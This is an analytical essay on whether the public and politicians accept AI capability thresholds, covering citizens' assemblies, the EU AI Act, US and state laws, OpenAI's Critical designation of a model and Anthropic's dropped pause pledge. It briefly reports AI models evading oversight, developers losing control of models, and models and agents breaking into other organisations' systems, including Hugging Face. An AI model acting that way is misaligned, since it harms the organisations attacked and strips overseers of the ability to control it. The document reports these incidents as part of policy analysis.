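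The organisers also had a stake in the answer. The Future Society had helped launch a public campaign for AI red lines three months before the session. The session built on that campaign, and The Future Society analysed the transcripts itself. Participants were asked what should never be permitted, which encouraged them to propose prohibitions, just as the questions about agents encouraged them to think of uses.

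The London experts and the Swiss citizens both worried about cybercrime, but otherwise their lists were quite different. The experts spent much of their time on catastrophes, while the citizens concentrated on work, education and the origin of what they read and see. But the experts had been asked about unacceptable risks, while the citizens were free to discuss anything, so the difference doesn't show that ordinary people care less about catastrophic risks. Many of the Swiss survey respondents were worried about uncontrollable AI. Only an assembly given the same question as the experts would show how far their priorities differ.

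### Designs for a global assembly

A frontier model released in one country can cause harm in another, so a national assembly would leave out many of the people at risk. An article in Fortune (2023) proposed a global assembly on AI to run alongside local ones. The proposal was based on the Conference on the Future of Europe, which combined four panels of 200 randomly selected citizens with a multilingual website and several national panels.

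The British group Connected by Data later set out five options, which The Living Library summarises. Citizens could review the results of AI summits and scientific reports, form an independent global assembly, hold linked discussions around the world, contribute through an online platform, or discuss AI in assemblies on other subjects. The first would suit thresholds fairly well, because citizens would respond to something experts had already written.

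Because public deliberation takes time, the political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, proposes starting with the fastest method and moving to slower ones as they become ready. AI companies would first use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what they want from AI and what it should never be allowed to do. Their answers could produce a draft within months. Smaller groups would then debate and correct the draft online, and local and national assemblies would feed into a final global assembly that could approve, change or replace it.

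Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy, since chatbot users don't represent humanity and the models that summarise their answers are biased. She replies that many democratic constitutions at first excluded women and were later corrected. The comparison has limits, because the companies would ask the questions and process the answers while still selling the product. She wants the United Nations to convene the final assembly partly so that the companies don't control the process.

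Even a successful consultation of this kind would probably produce red lines and broad principles. Capability thresholds need more updating, because tests change and models become dangerous in new ways. Frazier (2026), in *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, proposes an American design that allows for such updating, though he intends it for the documents that set out a model's values. After three months of training, a council of 100 citizens chosen by lot would serve for two years and select three such documents. Companies that wanted federal contracts would have to adopt one.

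The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body, would test how models performed under each document. If new capabilities made a document inadequate, the center could call the citizens back and suggest amendments. The same arrangement could let citizens approve a threshold and revisit it when the science changed. But experts from government and industry would write the training materials, and the center would decide when the citizens needed to meet again.

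## How lawmakers and governments have responded to threshold rules

Governments and legislatures have passed, vetoed, weakened and repealed several rules that resemble capability thresholds, though no citizens' assembly seems to have ruled on one. Politicians answer to voters, so their decisions are some evidence of which limits a democracy will accept. The evidence is indirect, because most voters will never have heard of a given rule, and a legislator may support it because scientists advise it, companies have stopped opposing it, or the other party dislikes it.

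### The EU's compute threshold

According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, the AI Act places a general-purpose model in the "systemic risk" group if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ operations, so compute serves as a proxy for the capabilities that the legal test concerns.

Engineers often estimate a model's training operations as six times the number of its adjustable values times the number of text fragments it learns from. A model with 100 billion values and 15 trillion fragments would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. Doubling the text would put it over. The developer could then contest the presumption of systemic risk. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains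 that the developer must show, from the model's capabilities, that it poses no such risk.

The test is also relative. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) defines the group as the most advanced models at a given time and any with an equivalent impact. In principle, a model could leave the group because rivals had overtaken it, while remaining just as useful to a terrorist. Company thresholds for weapons uplift instead describe a level of help that doesn't depend on which model is most advanced.

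A model in the group can still go on sale, but its developer has to notify the Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and guard against theft. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists the dangers that developers must address, including weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. Article 101 of the Act caps those fines at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

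The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member governments object within a few months. Article 51 requires it to update the threshold when necessary to keep up with the technology, and lets it add benchmarks and other indicators of ability. The Commission could therefore move the EU towards a true capability threshold, and elected politicians would have only a veto over the details.

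### What the scientific panel may do

The Act gives independent scientists a formal role, but they can't set the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* lists 60 members, mostly academics, who serve renewable two-year terms. Their main power is to send the AI Office a "qualified alert", which the European Commission's *Article 90* allows when the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the systemic-risk group.

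According to the European Commission's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), an alert needs the support of at least a simple majority of members and must set out the facts and reasons. The Commission may investigate after informing a board of member-state representatives. It may also place the model in the systemic-risk group, even if the model's training took fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Both steps are optional, so the Commission could take neither even if 31 scientists agreed that a small model was dangerous.

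National governments also influenced who could join the panel. Zenner (2025) reports in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that they pressed the Commission to reserve a place for each member state and four-fifths of the seats for people from the EU and its close partners. Zenner, who advises a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply a specialist in such a young field, but the final panel has one member from each. Quotas may reduce the panel's expertise, but they could make its advice easier to accept in countries that would otherwise have had no member on it.

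The panel draws on a fairly small community. Its members include Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the paper on risk thresholds by Koessler and colleagues. On 9 October 2026, the panel held a special meeting on incidents in which developers had lost control of models and on AI systems that help improve themselves.

The Irish Times' *'You should freak out'* (2026) reports that the Commission has also hired outside specialists to help officials spot signs of models evading human oversight. They include METR, an American non-profit that tests whether models could cause catastrophic harm. METR's head, Beth Barnes, had told a podcast that she would expect "the world in general" to agree that faster access to AI's benefits isn't worth a whole-number percentage risk of destroying civilisation. She may be right, but this is a guess, and her expertise in testing models gives her no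 special knowledge of public opinion.

### What the Code of Practice leaves to developers

The AI Act sets no figure for acceptable risk. The code of practice's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, shows how much of that decision the code leaves to developers. Independent experts appointed by the Commission drafted the chapter over nine months, with comments from developers, civil society and other specialists.

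A company that signs the code must define measurable tiers of risk based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. For weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation, the company can't replace these tiers with another criterion. In practice, the code therefore requires capability thresholds for the dangers that most concern specialists, even though the Act uses compute to decide which models it covers.

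The company must also explain how it will use the tiers to judge whether the risk is acceptable, and why that method is good enough. It must leave a safety margin in case its tests understate the model's abilities or users find a way around the safeguards. If the company decides the risk is unacceptable, it may not proceed until it has reduced that risk, which can mean withholding the model or recalling one already on sale.

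In the worked example earlier, a parliament chose a tolerable risk and a regulator turned it into a threshold of 2 percentage points. Under the code, one company could set its threshold at 2 points and another at 20. Both would comply if their justifications satisfied the AI Office, which sees a detailed report on each model before it reaches the market. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, but it has no public limit to compare the company's threshold with.

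Developers don't have to consult the public either. Their frameworks must describe whether outsiders, including governments, influence the decision to proceed with a model, and a company could truthfully answer that they don't. The code's opening principles recognise the importance of involving "expert or lay representatives" of civil society, without specifying when or how. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, notes that any person can complain to the AI Office about a suspected breach. The biology teacher could complain if a developer ignored its own threshold, but she would find it much harder to argue that the threshold was too high.

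Most of the large developers accepted these terms. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. Elon Musk's company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Act's duties still apply to companies that refuse to sign, so a signature shows that a company prefers this way of complying, but not necessarily that it supports the law.

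### The American reporting rule and its repeal

In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the European figure. They had to describe the training, their protections for the model's weights, and the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, officials set a lower threshold of 10²³ because even a fairly small one might help someone design a pathogen.

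The administration chose both numbers without a vote in Congress, and the Secretary of Commerce could revise them. The order also did not set a capability threshold, because a company could still release a model after reporting an alarming test result.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In its 2024 platform, the Republican Party had promised to repeal what it called a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". But the order also covered civil rights, immigration and the government's own use of AI, so its repeal wasn't specifically a rejection of the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Many voters who backed the platform had probably never heard of the reporting rule.

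### The veto in California

California's legislature went further in 2024 with Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors, be able to shut their models down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold. The bill would also have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee the rules.

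Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting mainly to what it measured. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored where people used a system, so it would have applied strict standards to a large model doing basic tasks but not to a small one making critical decisions.

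These are reasonable objections to a compute threshold, but they don't apply to capability thresholds. Newsom said the central question was whether to regulate by cost and computation or to "evaluate the system's actual risks", and the purpose of a capability threshold is closer to the second. He also agreed that safety protocols were necessary and that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wanted the rules to be based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reports that he enlisted leading figures in the field to help.

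Some supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom. *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that he seemed to be rejecting the bill for not going far enough, and doubted that he would have signed a stricter version. In a press release from the California State Senate, Teri Olle of the campaign group Economic Security California Action blamed the "enduring power and influence of the deep pocketed tech industry".

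Newsom had faced pressure over the bill. Fortune (2024) reports that OpenAI warned it could drive businesses out of California, and that Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, urged a veto to protect innovation. Newsom began his message by noting that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were based in the state. None of this proves that his stated reasons were insincere, since a governor can worry about jobs and also think a threshold is badly designed.

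### What California and New York enacted

Newsom's later decisions are a better test of his reasons. On 29 September 2025, a year after the veto, he signed Senate Bill 53, which again defines a frontier model by 10²⁶ training operations. Its main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Revenue is no better than training cost at identifying small but dangerous models, so the new law left the gap that he had said could give people a false sense of security.

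The bigger change was in the duties the threshold triggered. Under SB 53, a large developer has to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents. The law does not require outside audits or a shutdown mechanism, and it has no general ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. This suggests that the duties had been a larger obstacle than the compute threshold, though Newsom might also have changed his mind. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the group he convened after the veto, accepted training compute as a useful measure but advised combining it with others.

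In SB 53, elected politicians made a value judgement about how severe a harm must be to count as catastrophic. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how probable such harm must be and leaves that decision to developers, who must describe the capability thresholds they use to identify a catastrophic risk.

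New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law closer to California's, and she signed it that December. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

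| Rule | What brings a model or company into scope | Who chose it | Who can revise it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators | The Commission, subject to a veto | In force |
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for biological data | The Biden administration | The Secretary of Commerce | Revoked in 2025 |
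| SB 1047 | 10²⁶ operations and a training cost above $100 million | California's legislature | A state agency, for the number of operations | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with most duties for companies earning above $500 million | California's legislature | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | New York's legislature and governor | The legislature | Takes effect in 2027 |

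Politicians in all these places accepted using the number of computing operations to decide whom a rule covers. None of the five rules states how much help with a weapon is too much. When a bill would have banned the release of a dangerous model, the governor removed the ban or vetoed the bill.

### The case against binding limits

American officials most often cite competition with China. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that February that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". On this view, a threshold that delays an American model gives a rival time to catch up, and the rival may take fewer precautions.

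The strength of this argument depends on what the threshold requires. The United States could lose its lead during a long halt, but publishing a framework would hardly slow a company with $500 million in revenue. Some safeguards would even help in a race. The European code requires companies to protect their models against theft, and a Chinese competitor would gain far more from stealing a model's weights than from a few weeks' delay.

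Opponents also fear that rules will suppress useful work before anyone has seen much harm. Vance warned that too much regulation could kill a transformative industry just as it was taking off. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 1047, answered similar criticism by saying that his bill was "light-touch" and matched safety commitments that many companies had already made voluntarily. That is a fair answer on safety plans, but a company that already does what the law requires may still object to a legal duty, because it can change a voluntary promise that becomes inconvenient without being fined by a court.

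The third argument is that large companies will use regulation to keep out smaller ones. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Vance had made the same point more gently, suggesting that when a big incumbent calls for safety rules, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the incumbent.

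The American state laws address part of this objection by exempting companies below $500 million in revenue from most of their duties. The objection has more force in Europe, where the threshold has no revenue test and cheaper computing will bring smaller developers over it, although the code allows them simpler ways to comply. Even when start-ups are exempt, big companies can gain influence because laws like California's hold them to frameworks they wrote themselves.

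### President Trump and the White House accord

Trump has generally opposed binding limits, including those set by other governments. Soares reports that when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a separate competition law, Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". In December 2025, he signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

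His allies in Congress had tried to stop the states through legislation. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have blocked the enforcement of most state AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 that July to remove the provision. Senators of both parties were unwilling to stop states from regulating AI in this way, but some were protecting rules on child safety or performers' voices, so the vote isn't evidence that 99 senators support thresholds for frontier models.

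*Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (Axios, 2026) reports that Trump rejected new guardrails in September 2026, even as several AI executives called for a slower pace. Two weeks later, on 29 September, he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026), the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, and Trump planned to name someone to oversee it.

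The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". Its reported terms cover how companies supervise themselves and set no limit on how capable a model may become. An external auditor would still partly provide the independent verification that the specialists in Schuett and colleagues' survey wanted most. The accord also shows that Trump's opposition has limits, since he was willing to endorse outside checks on AI companies as long as the law didn't require those checks.

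### Surveys and appeals of legislators

Legislators' votes reflect party discipline and bargaining as well as their own views, so a confidential survey could be a better guide to what they think. No survey seems to have asked members of a national legislature about a specific capability threshold. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a fairly similar group, local policymakers, but did not ask them about such a threshold. They ran the survey in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

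A majority of the city and county officials surveyed supported government oversight of AI. Democrats were more supportive than Republicans, but support among Republicans rose to a majority between the two surveys. Many officials felt they knew too little to make decisions about AI, which could make them more willing to defer to specialists, or to the first lobbyist who explains the subject to them. These officials don't regulate frontier models, and their answers are three years old.

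Signed appeals are more specific, but they leave out the views of everyone who refused to sign. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians from several parties had backed a statement by the campaign group ControlAI. They made up roughly 7% of the approximately 1,450 members of Parliament's two houses. The statement warned that superintelligent systems would endanger national and global security, and called for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. It did not specify a threshold or who should set one.

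Individual politicians have also pressed regulators to use the powers they already have. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. 高 reports that he urged the AI Office to act more forcefully. His complaint was about enforcement, and he did not dispute the Act's thresholds.

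### Experts, lobbying and party politics

When experts and lobbyists want the same thing, as in the dispute over raising the EU's threshold, it is hard to tell whether politicians are following the experts. The experts who drafted the safety chapter had assumed that the systemic-risk rules would apply to only 5 to 15 providers. When they finished in July 2025, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. They wanted the Commission to update the figure, make it easier for developers to contest their classification, and consider thresholds based on capability.

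Others wanted a higher threshold for commercial reasons. That same month, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany were pushing to raise it to reduce the burden on local firms, while Bengio and other experts supported a revision. In November, the technology lobby group CCIA criticised the Commission for missing a chance to raise an "outdated" threshold (Euronews, 2025). If the Commission had raised the threshold, different observers would have seen the decision as deference to science, to industry or to two powerful governments.

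No effort to change the EU AI Act's compute threshold has succeeded so far, and the official text was unchanged in late July. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that in February the Commission made reviewing the threshold a priority but planned to set aside work on the criteria for systemic risk. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026), Bertuzzi wrote in April that the Commission had still not committed to an update, although tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Lawmakers delayed other parts of the Act, but The National Law Review notes that they kept the original timetable for the duties on the largest models.

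Most of the specialists surveyed by Schuett and colleagues wanted both outside verification and government enforcement. SB 1047 would have required outside audits and given the state power to act against dangerous releases. SB 53 does not require audits or a halt to such releases. On these points, where experts and companies disagreed, California ended up closer to what the industry preferred.

Experts disagreed about SB 1047, so Newsom could still say that he had listened to them. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill. Fei-Fei Li, a prominent computer scientist at Stanford, publicly opposed it. Newsom then chose her as one of the three leaders of his expert group, which shows that a politician who promises to follow scientific advice can choose advisers who already share his doubts.

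Party politics explains some decisions better than others. A new president revoked the federal reporting rule, although no new evidence about the 10²⁶ threshold had appeared since it was set. But the fight over SB 1047 was mostly among Democrats. Wiener wrote the bill, Pelosi opposed it and Newsom vetoed it, so party loyalty could hardly have helped a Democratic voter in California decide which of them to believe.

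## Public reaction when companies reached or changed their own thresholds

American and European laws mostly let developers set their own capability thresholds, so the public depends on companies to act on them. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy and dropped an earlier pledge to pause. In September, OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and released it with its most advanced cyber functions restricted. Pollsters measured American opinion of AI after both decisions but reported no results about either one.

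### What OpenAI had promised

Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, with suitable tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets, given only a broad goal. OpenAI feared that a single attacker with such a model could hack military or industrial systems.

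A model at the lower High level needs strong safeguards before release. A Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. The halt described earlier applies until OpenAI has specified what would meet a Critical standard.

Critics pointed out in 2025 that this standard did not yet exist. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary from that year, criticized OpenAI for not having worked out its response to Critical models. It also said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be about its safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of another clause, which lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

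Some readers expected the "Critical" threshold to trigger much stronger action than OpenAI promised in its framework. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on LessWrong, described it as the point at which a company should stop training the model, ideally return to an earlier version, and delete the model if necessary. Someone who read it that way could support the threshold and still be shocked to see a model that had reached it on sale.

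### What OpenAI did

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It paused any internal work on the model that did not meet its new security controls and let the rest continue. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for the company's latest models intended for release. OpenAI was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August.

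OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced the formal designation on 1 September. In expert-led tests, Astra had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the host computer. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user's access into full control. In the same announcement, OpenAI judged Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. A small group of testers would get the advanced cyber functions first, followed by more people doing defensive work.

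Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends partly on when the duty to halt began. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI could say it had already specified the necessary safeguards. If it began on 7 August, the case is harder to judge, because some Astra training and testing continued during the next 25 days. OpenAI could reply that it had stopped the work that fell short of its new controls. But the framework called for halting development until a Critical standard existed, and a strict reader could reasonably object that development continued while OpenAI was writing the standard.

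OpenAI's two-week pause is not clear evidence that its Critical threshold worked. In August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to both Astra's test results and a security incident involving other models. In September, it linked the two-week pause to the incident alone, so it might have paused even without a Critical threshold.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. It also reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests where people tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve of these requests therefore got past the model's own refusals, though other filters might have caught them. OpenAI did not say what refusal rate would have been too low for release, so readers of the announcement could not check whether the safeguards were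 good enough. It promised more detail in a separate report at launch.

OpenAI argued that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), this could include tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user might have to review an action before the model continued, while a task running through a company's own software would stop. Customers were now experiencing some of the drawbacks that most polls leave out, but they might not know that a capability threshold had stopped their task.

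### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier promise was easier to understand. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the policy's first version, from 2023, matched capability levels with the protections each would require. Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level.

The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Anthropic was unwilling to bind itself alone, so it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It replaced the pledge with a roadmap for its safety work and published risk reports, with rules for choosing outside reviewers and giving them access.

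Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, defended the change in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset that the company was moving away from "hard commitments". But he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that earlier versions had warned the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He also conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

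That concession matters for public acceptance because someone who read a headline about a company promising to pause would probably have thought the promise was firm, and so would have accepted a stricter rule than the one Anthropic had written. It is unfair to accuse Anthropic of hiding the exception, since the text warned of it, but few people read a safety framework that closely.

The argument from competition has some merit. If Anthropic paused and a rival released an equally dangerous model a month later, the public might be no safer, and Anthropic would have less influence over the industry. But companies nearly always have competitors willing to go ahead. A pledge to pause is most useful when pausing is expensive, and an exception for competition cancels the pledge in many of those cases.

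The change could also limit legal enforcement, because California's power to fine developers for violating their own frameworks doesn't cover pledges they have removed.

Anthropic issued four more versions between April and July, roughly one every five weeks. It had revised the first version only three times in the 29 months before the rewrite. Frequent revisions can mean that a company is correcting mistakes quickly, but they also make it harder for outsiders to know which rule is in force. Anthropic lists marked-up copies showing the changes in versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not in version 3.0, which dropped the pledge. A marked-up copy of a complete rewrite might have been unreadable, but readers could have followed a short list of the abandoned commitments.

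### Opinion polls in September and October

Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online between 17 and 20 September. *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (Lange, 2026) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. More than half (55%) called slowing AI development a good thing and 13% called it a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. Most (73%) thought safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of other countries, while 23% put staying ahead first.

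In the September poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August and the highest share since the pollsters began asking in March. Only 11% thought the effect was positive. The September poll had a margin of error of 3 points, so a 3-point rise between two polls of similar size could easily be due to chance.

ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran a larger poll of 2,545 adults on 9–13 October. According to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57% considered AI bad for society and 42% considered it good. The negative share was 18 points higher than in the September poll three weeks earlier, but the difference probably has more to do with the questions than with any change in opinion. Half of the September respondents did not choose either side, whereas nearly everyone in the October poll did.

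In the October poll, 73% of respondents also saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, compared with 65% for the loss of many jobs and 33% for human extinction. Hacking is the danger that OpenAI's Critical threshold in cybersecurity is meant to prevent, but respondents were not asked whether the threshold was strict enough or whether restricted access made Astra safe to release.

Two-thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans and 80% of Democrats, said the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount. They answered after the White House accord, which evidently had not satisfied most Americans, although they may not have heard of it.

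In August, Just Capital (2026), an American non-profit that studies what the public expects of companies, asked people about a hypothetical pause in AI development. It found that 55% said a pause would increase their trust in AI models. Among people who used AI a few times a week, 78% supported a pause, even though regular users would seem to have more to lose from one. Because the question was hypothetical, the results don't show whether people trusted OpenAI more after its two-week pause, or whether they would still support a pause if it delayed a product they wanted.

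### Why the polls can't isolate the effect of a threshold

The September and October polls came soon after the Critical designation, but a great deal else happened around the same time:

| Date in 2026 | Event or poll |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause |
| 7 August | OpenAI can't rule out the Critical level |
| 18 August | OpenAI discloses its training pause |
| 1 September | OpenAI designates Astra as Critical |
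| September | An Anthropic researcher resigns in public; AI companies call for a slowdown |
| 17–20 September | Reuters/Ipsos poll of adults |
| 29 September | White House accord |
| 30 September–5 October | Reuters/Ipsos poll on AI risks and government |
| 9–13 October | ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll |
| 3 November | Midterm elections |

Over the summer, the news had also covered AI agents breaking into other organisations' systems. Ipsos respondents who said companies had not done enough might have been thinking of those incidents, the researcher's warning, a nearby data centre or a campaign advertisement. Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, which reports the AP-NORC poll, also mentions company warnings and the role of data centres in major election races.

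Opinion was also becoming more negative before September. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The second poll appeared five weeks after Anthropic's rewrite, but the rise could have happened at any time between the two polls. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reports a similar trend in polling by Bentley University and Gallup, in which the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31% to nearly 40% in a year.

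The Economist and YouGov ran a poll even closer to the date of the rewrite, on 6–9 March. In YouGov's *Many Americans think AI companies should be able to limit how US* (2026), 47% of respondents expected AI to have mostly or entirely negative effects on society and 16% expected mostly or entirely positive ones. The poll's questions about limits concerned the military's use of AI tools, so it is little help in judging how people saw Anthropic's decision to drop the pledge.

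Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that 62% of voters in the poll that ended on 5 October thought AI could get out of control and threaten the future of humankind, roughly the same share as in August 2025, before both companies' decisions. The decisions may have had little effect on this fear, or other events may have offset their effect. Many people were also already worried, which left fewer to persuade.

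A better test would have compared people interviewed just before OpenAI's announcement with people interviewed just after, but this would have required a poll that happened to be under way on 1 September. Researchers would also have needed to know which respondents had heard the news, since the announcement couldn't directly change the opinions of those who hadn't.

### Whether people knew about the thresholds

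None of the reported results shows that respondents had heard of OpenAI's Critical level or Anthropic's pledge to pause. The closest figure comes from the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, where 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for greater oversight and safety standards. Someone could follow that news without learning that OpenAI had a written threshold or that a model had reached it. People may also say they have followed a story when they have only seen a headline.

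The 73% who thought companies had not gone far enough were therefore not necessarily rejecting the companies' thresholds. Some might have been reassured to learn that OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development, and others more worried to learn that it had released a model at the highest danger level in its own framework.

### Learning from evidence or giving way under pressure

A company may revise a threshold, or its response to one, because it has learned something that makes the old rule look mistaken, because it has found the rule too expensive to follow, or both. In any of these cases, it has a reason to describe the revision as the result of learning.

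The case that changes reflected learning is stronger for OpenAI. *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) described the framework as a "living document" long before the company had a model like Astra. When Astra approached the Critical level, OpenAI did not raise the threshold to avoid the label. The two conditions it applied in September were essentially the same as those it had published in 2025, and it extended its monitoring to more of its training. But OpenAI was under commercial pressure when it worked out what a Critical model would require, and it then decided for itself that it had met those requirements. Axios reported that the rewrite of the framework mentioned earlier began because OpenAI's models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds. A company may know the most about the danger at that point, but that is also when a strict rule does the most harm to its business.

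Anthropic's rewrite looks more like dropping a limit under pressure, because the company cited competitors' behaviour as its reason for abandoning the pledge. Rivals' decisions don't make a model less dangerous. Anthropic can fairly claim to have learned that other companies would not join it and that pausing alone might achieve little. But this argument is about whether the pledge would work, and it may not persuade people who valued the pledge as a moral commitment.

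The direction of changes over time would help separate the two explanations. A company that learns from evidence should sometimes find that a threshold was too lax and tighten it, even when this delays a product. If its rules loosen whenever a model approaches them, pressure is the more likely explanation. Two or three revisions are too few to show such a pattern. A single framework can also become stricter in one respect and looser in another, as the industry as a whole has done with OpenAI's monitoring and Anthropic's pledge.

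Companies could also make each revision easier to judge. Before testing a model, they could publish which test results would stop its release. When they changed a rule, they could state what the old version would have required for the latest model and which new evidence justified the change. Outside reviewers with no stake in the release could then judge whether that evidence would have persuaded them to make the same change.

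OpenAI's rewritten framework should allow part of this comparison by showing whether it still requires a halt when a model reaches a Critical level without adequate safeguards, and whether it defines "adequate" more precisely than the 2025 version did. If OpenAI has removed the halt, it will matter whether the company can point to something it learned from Astra that made the halt unnecessary, or only to what it lost through the delay.
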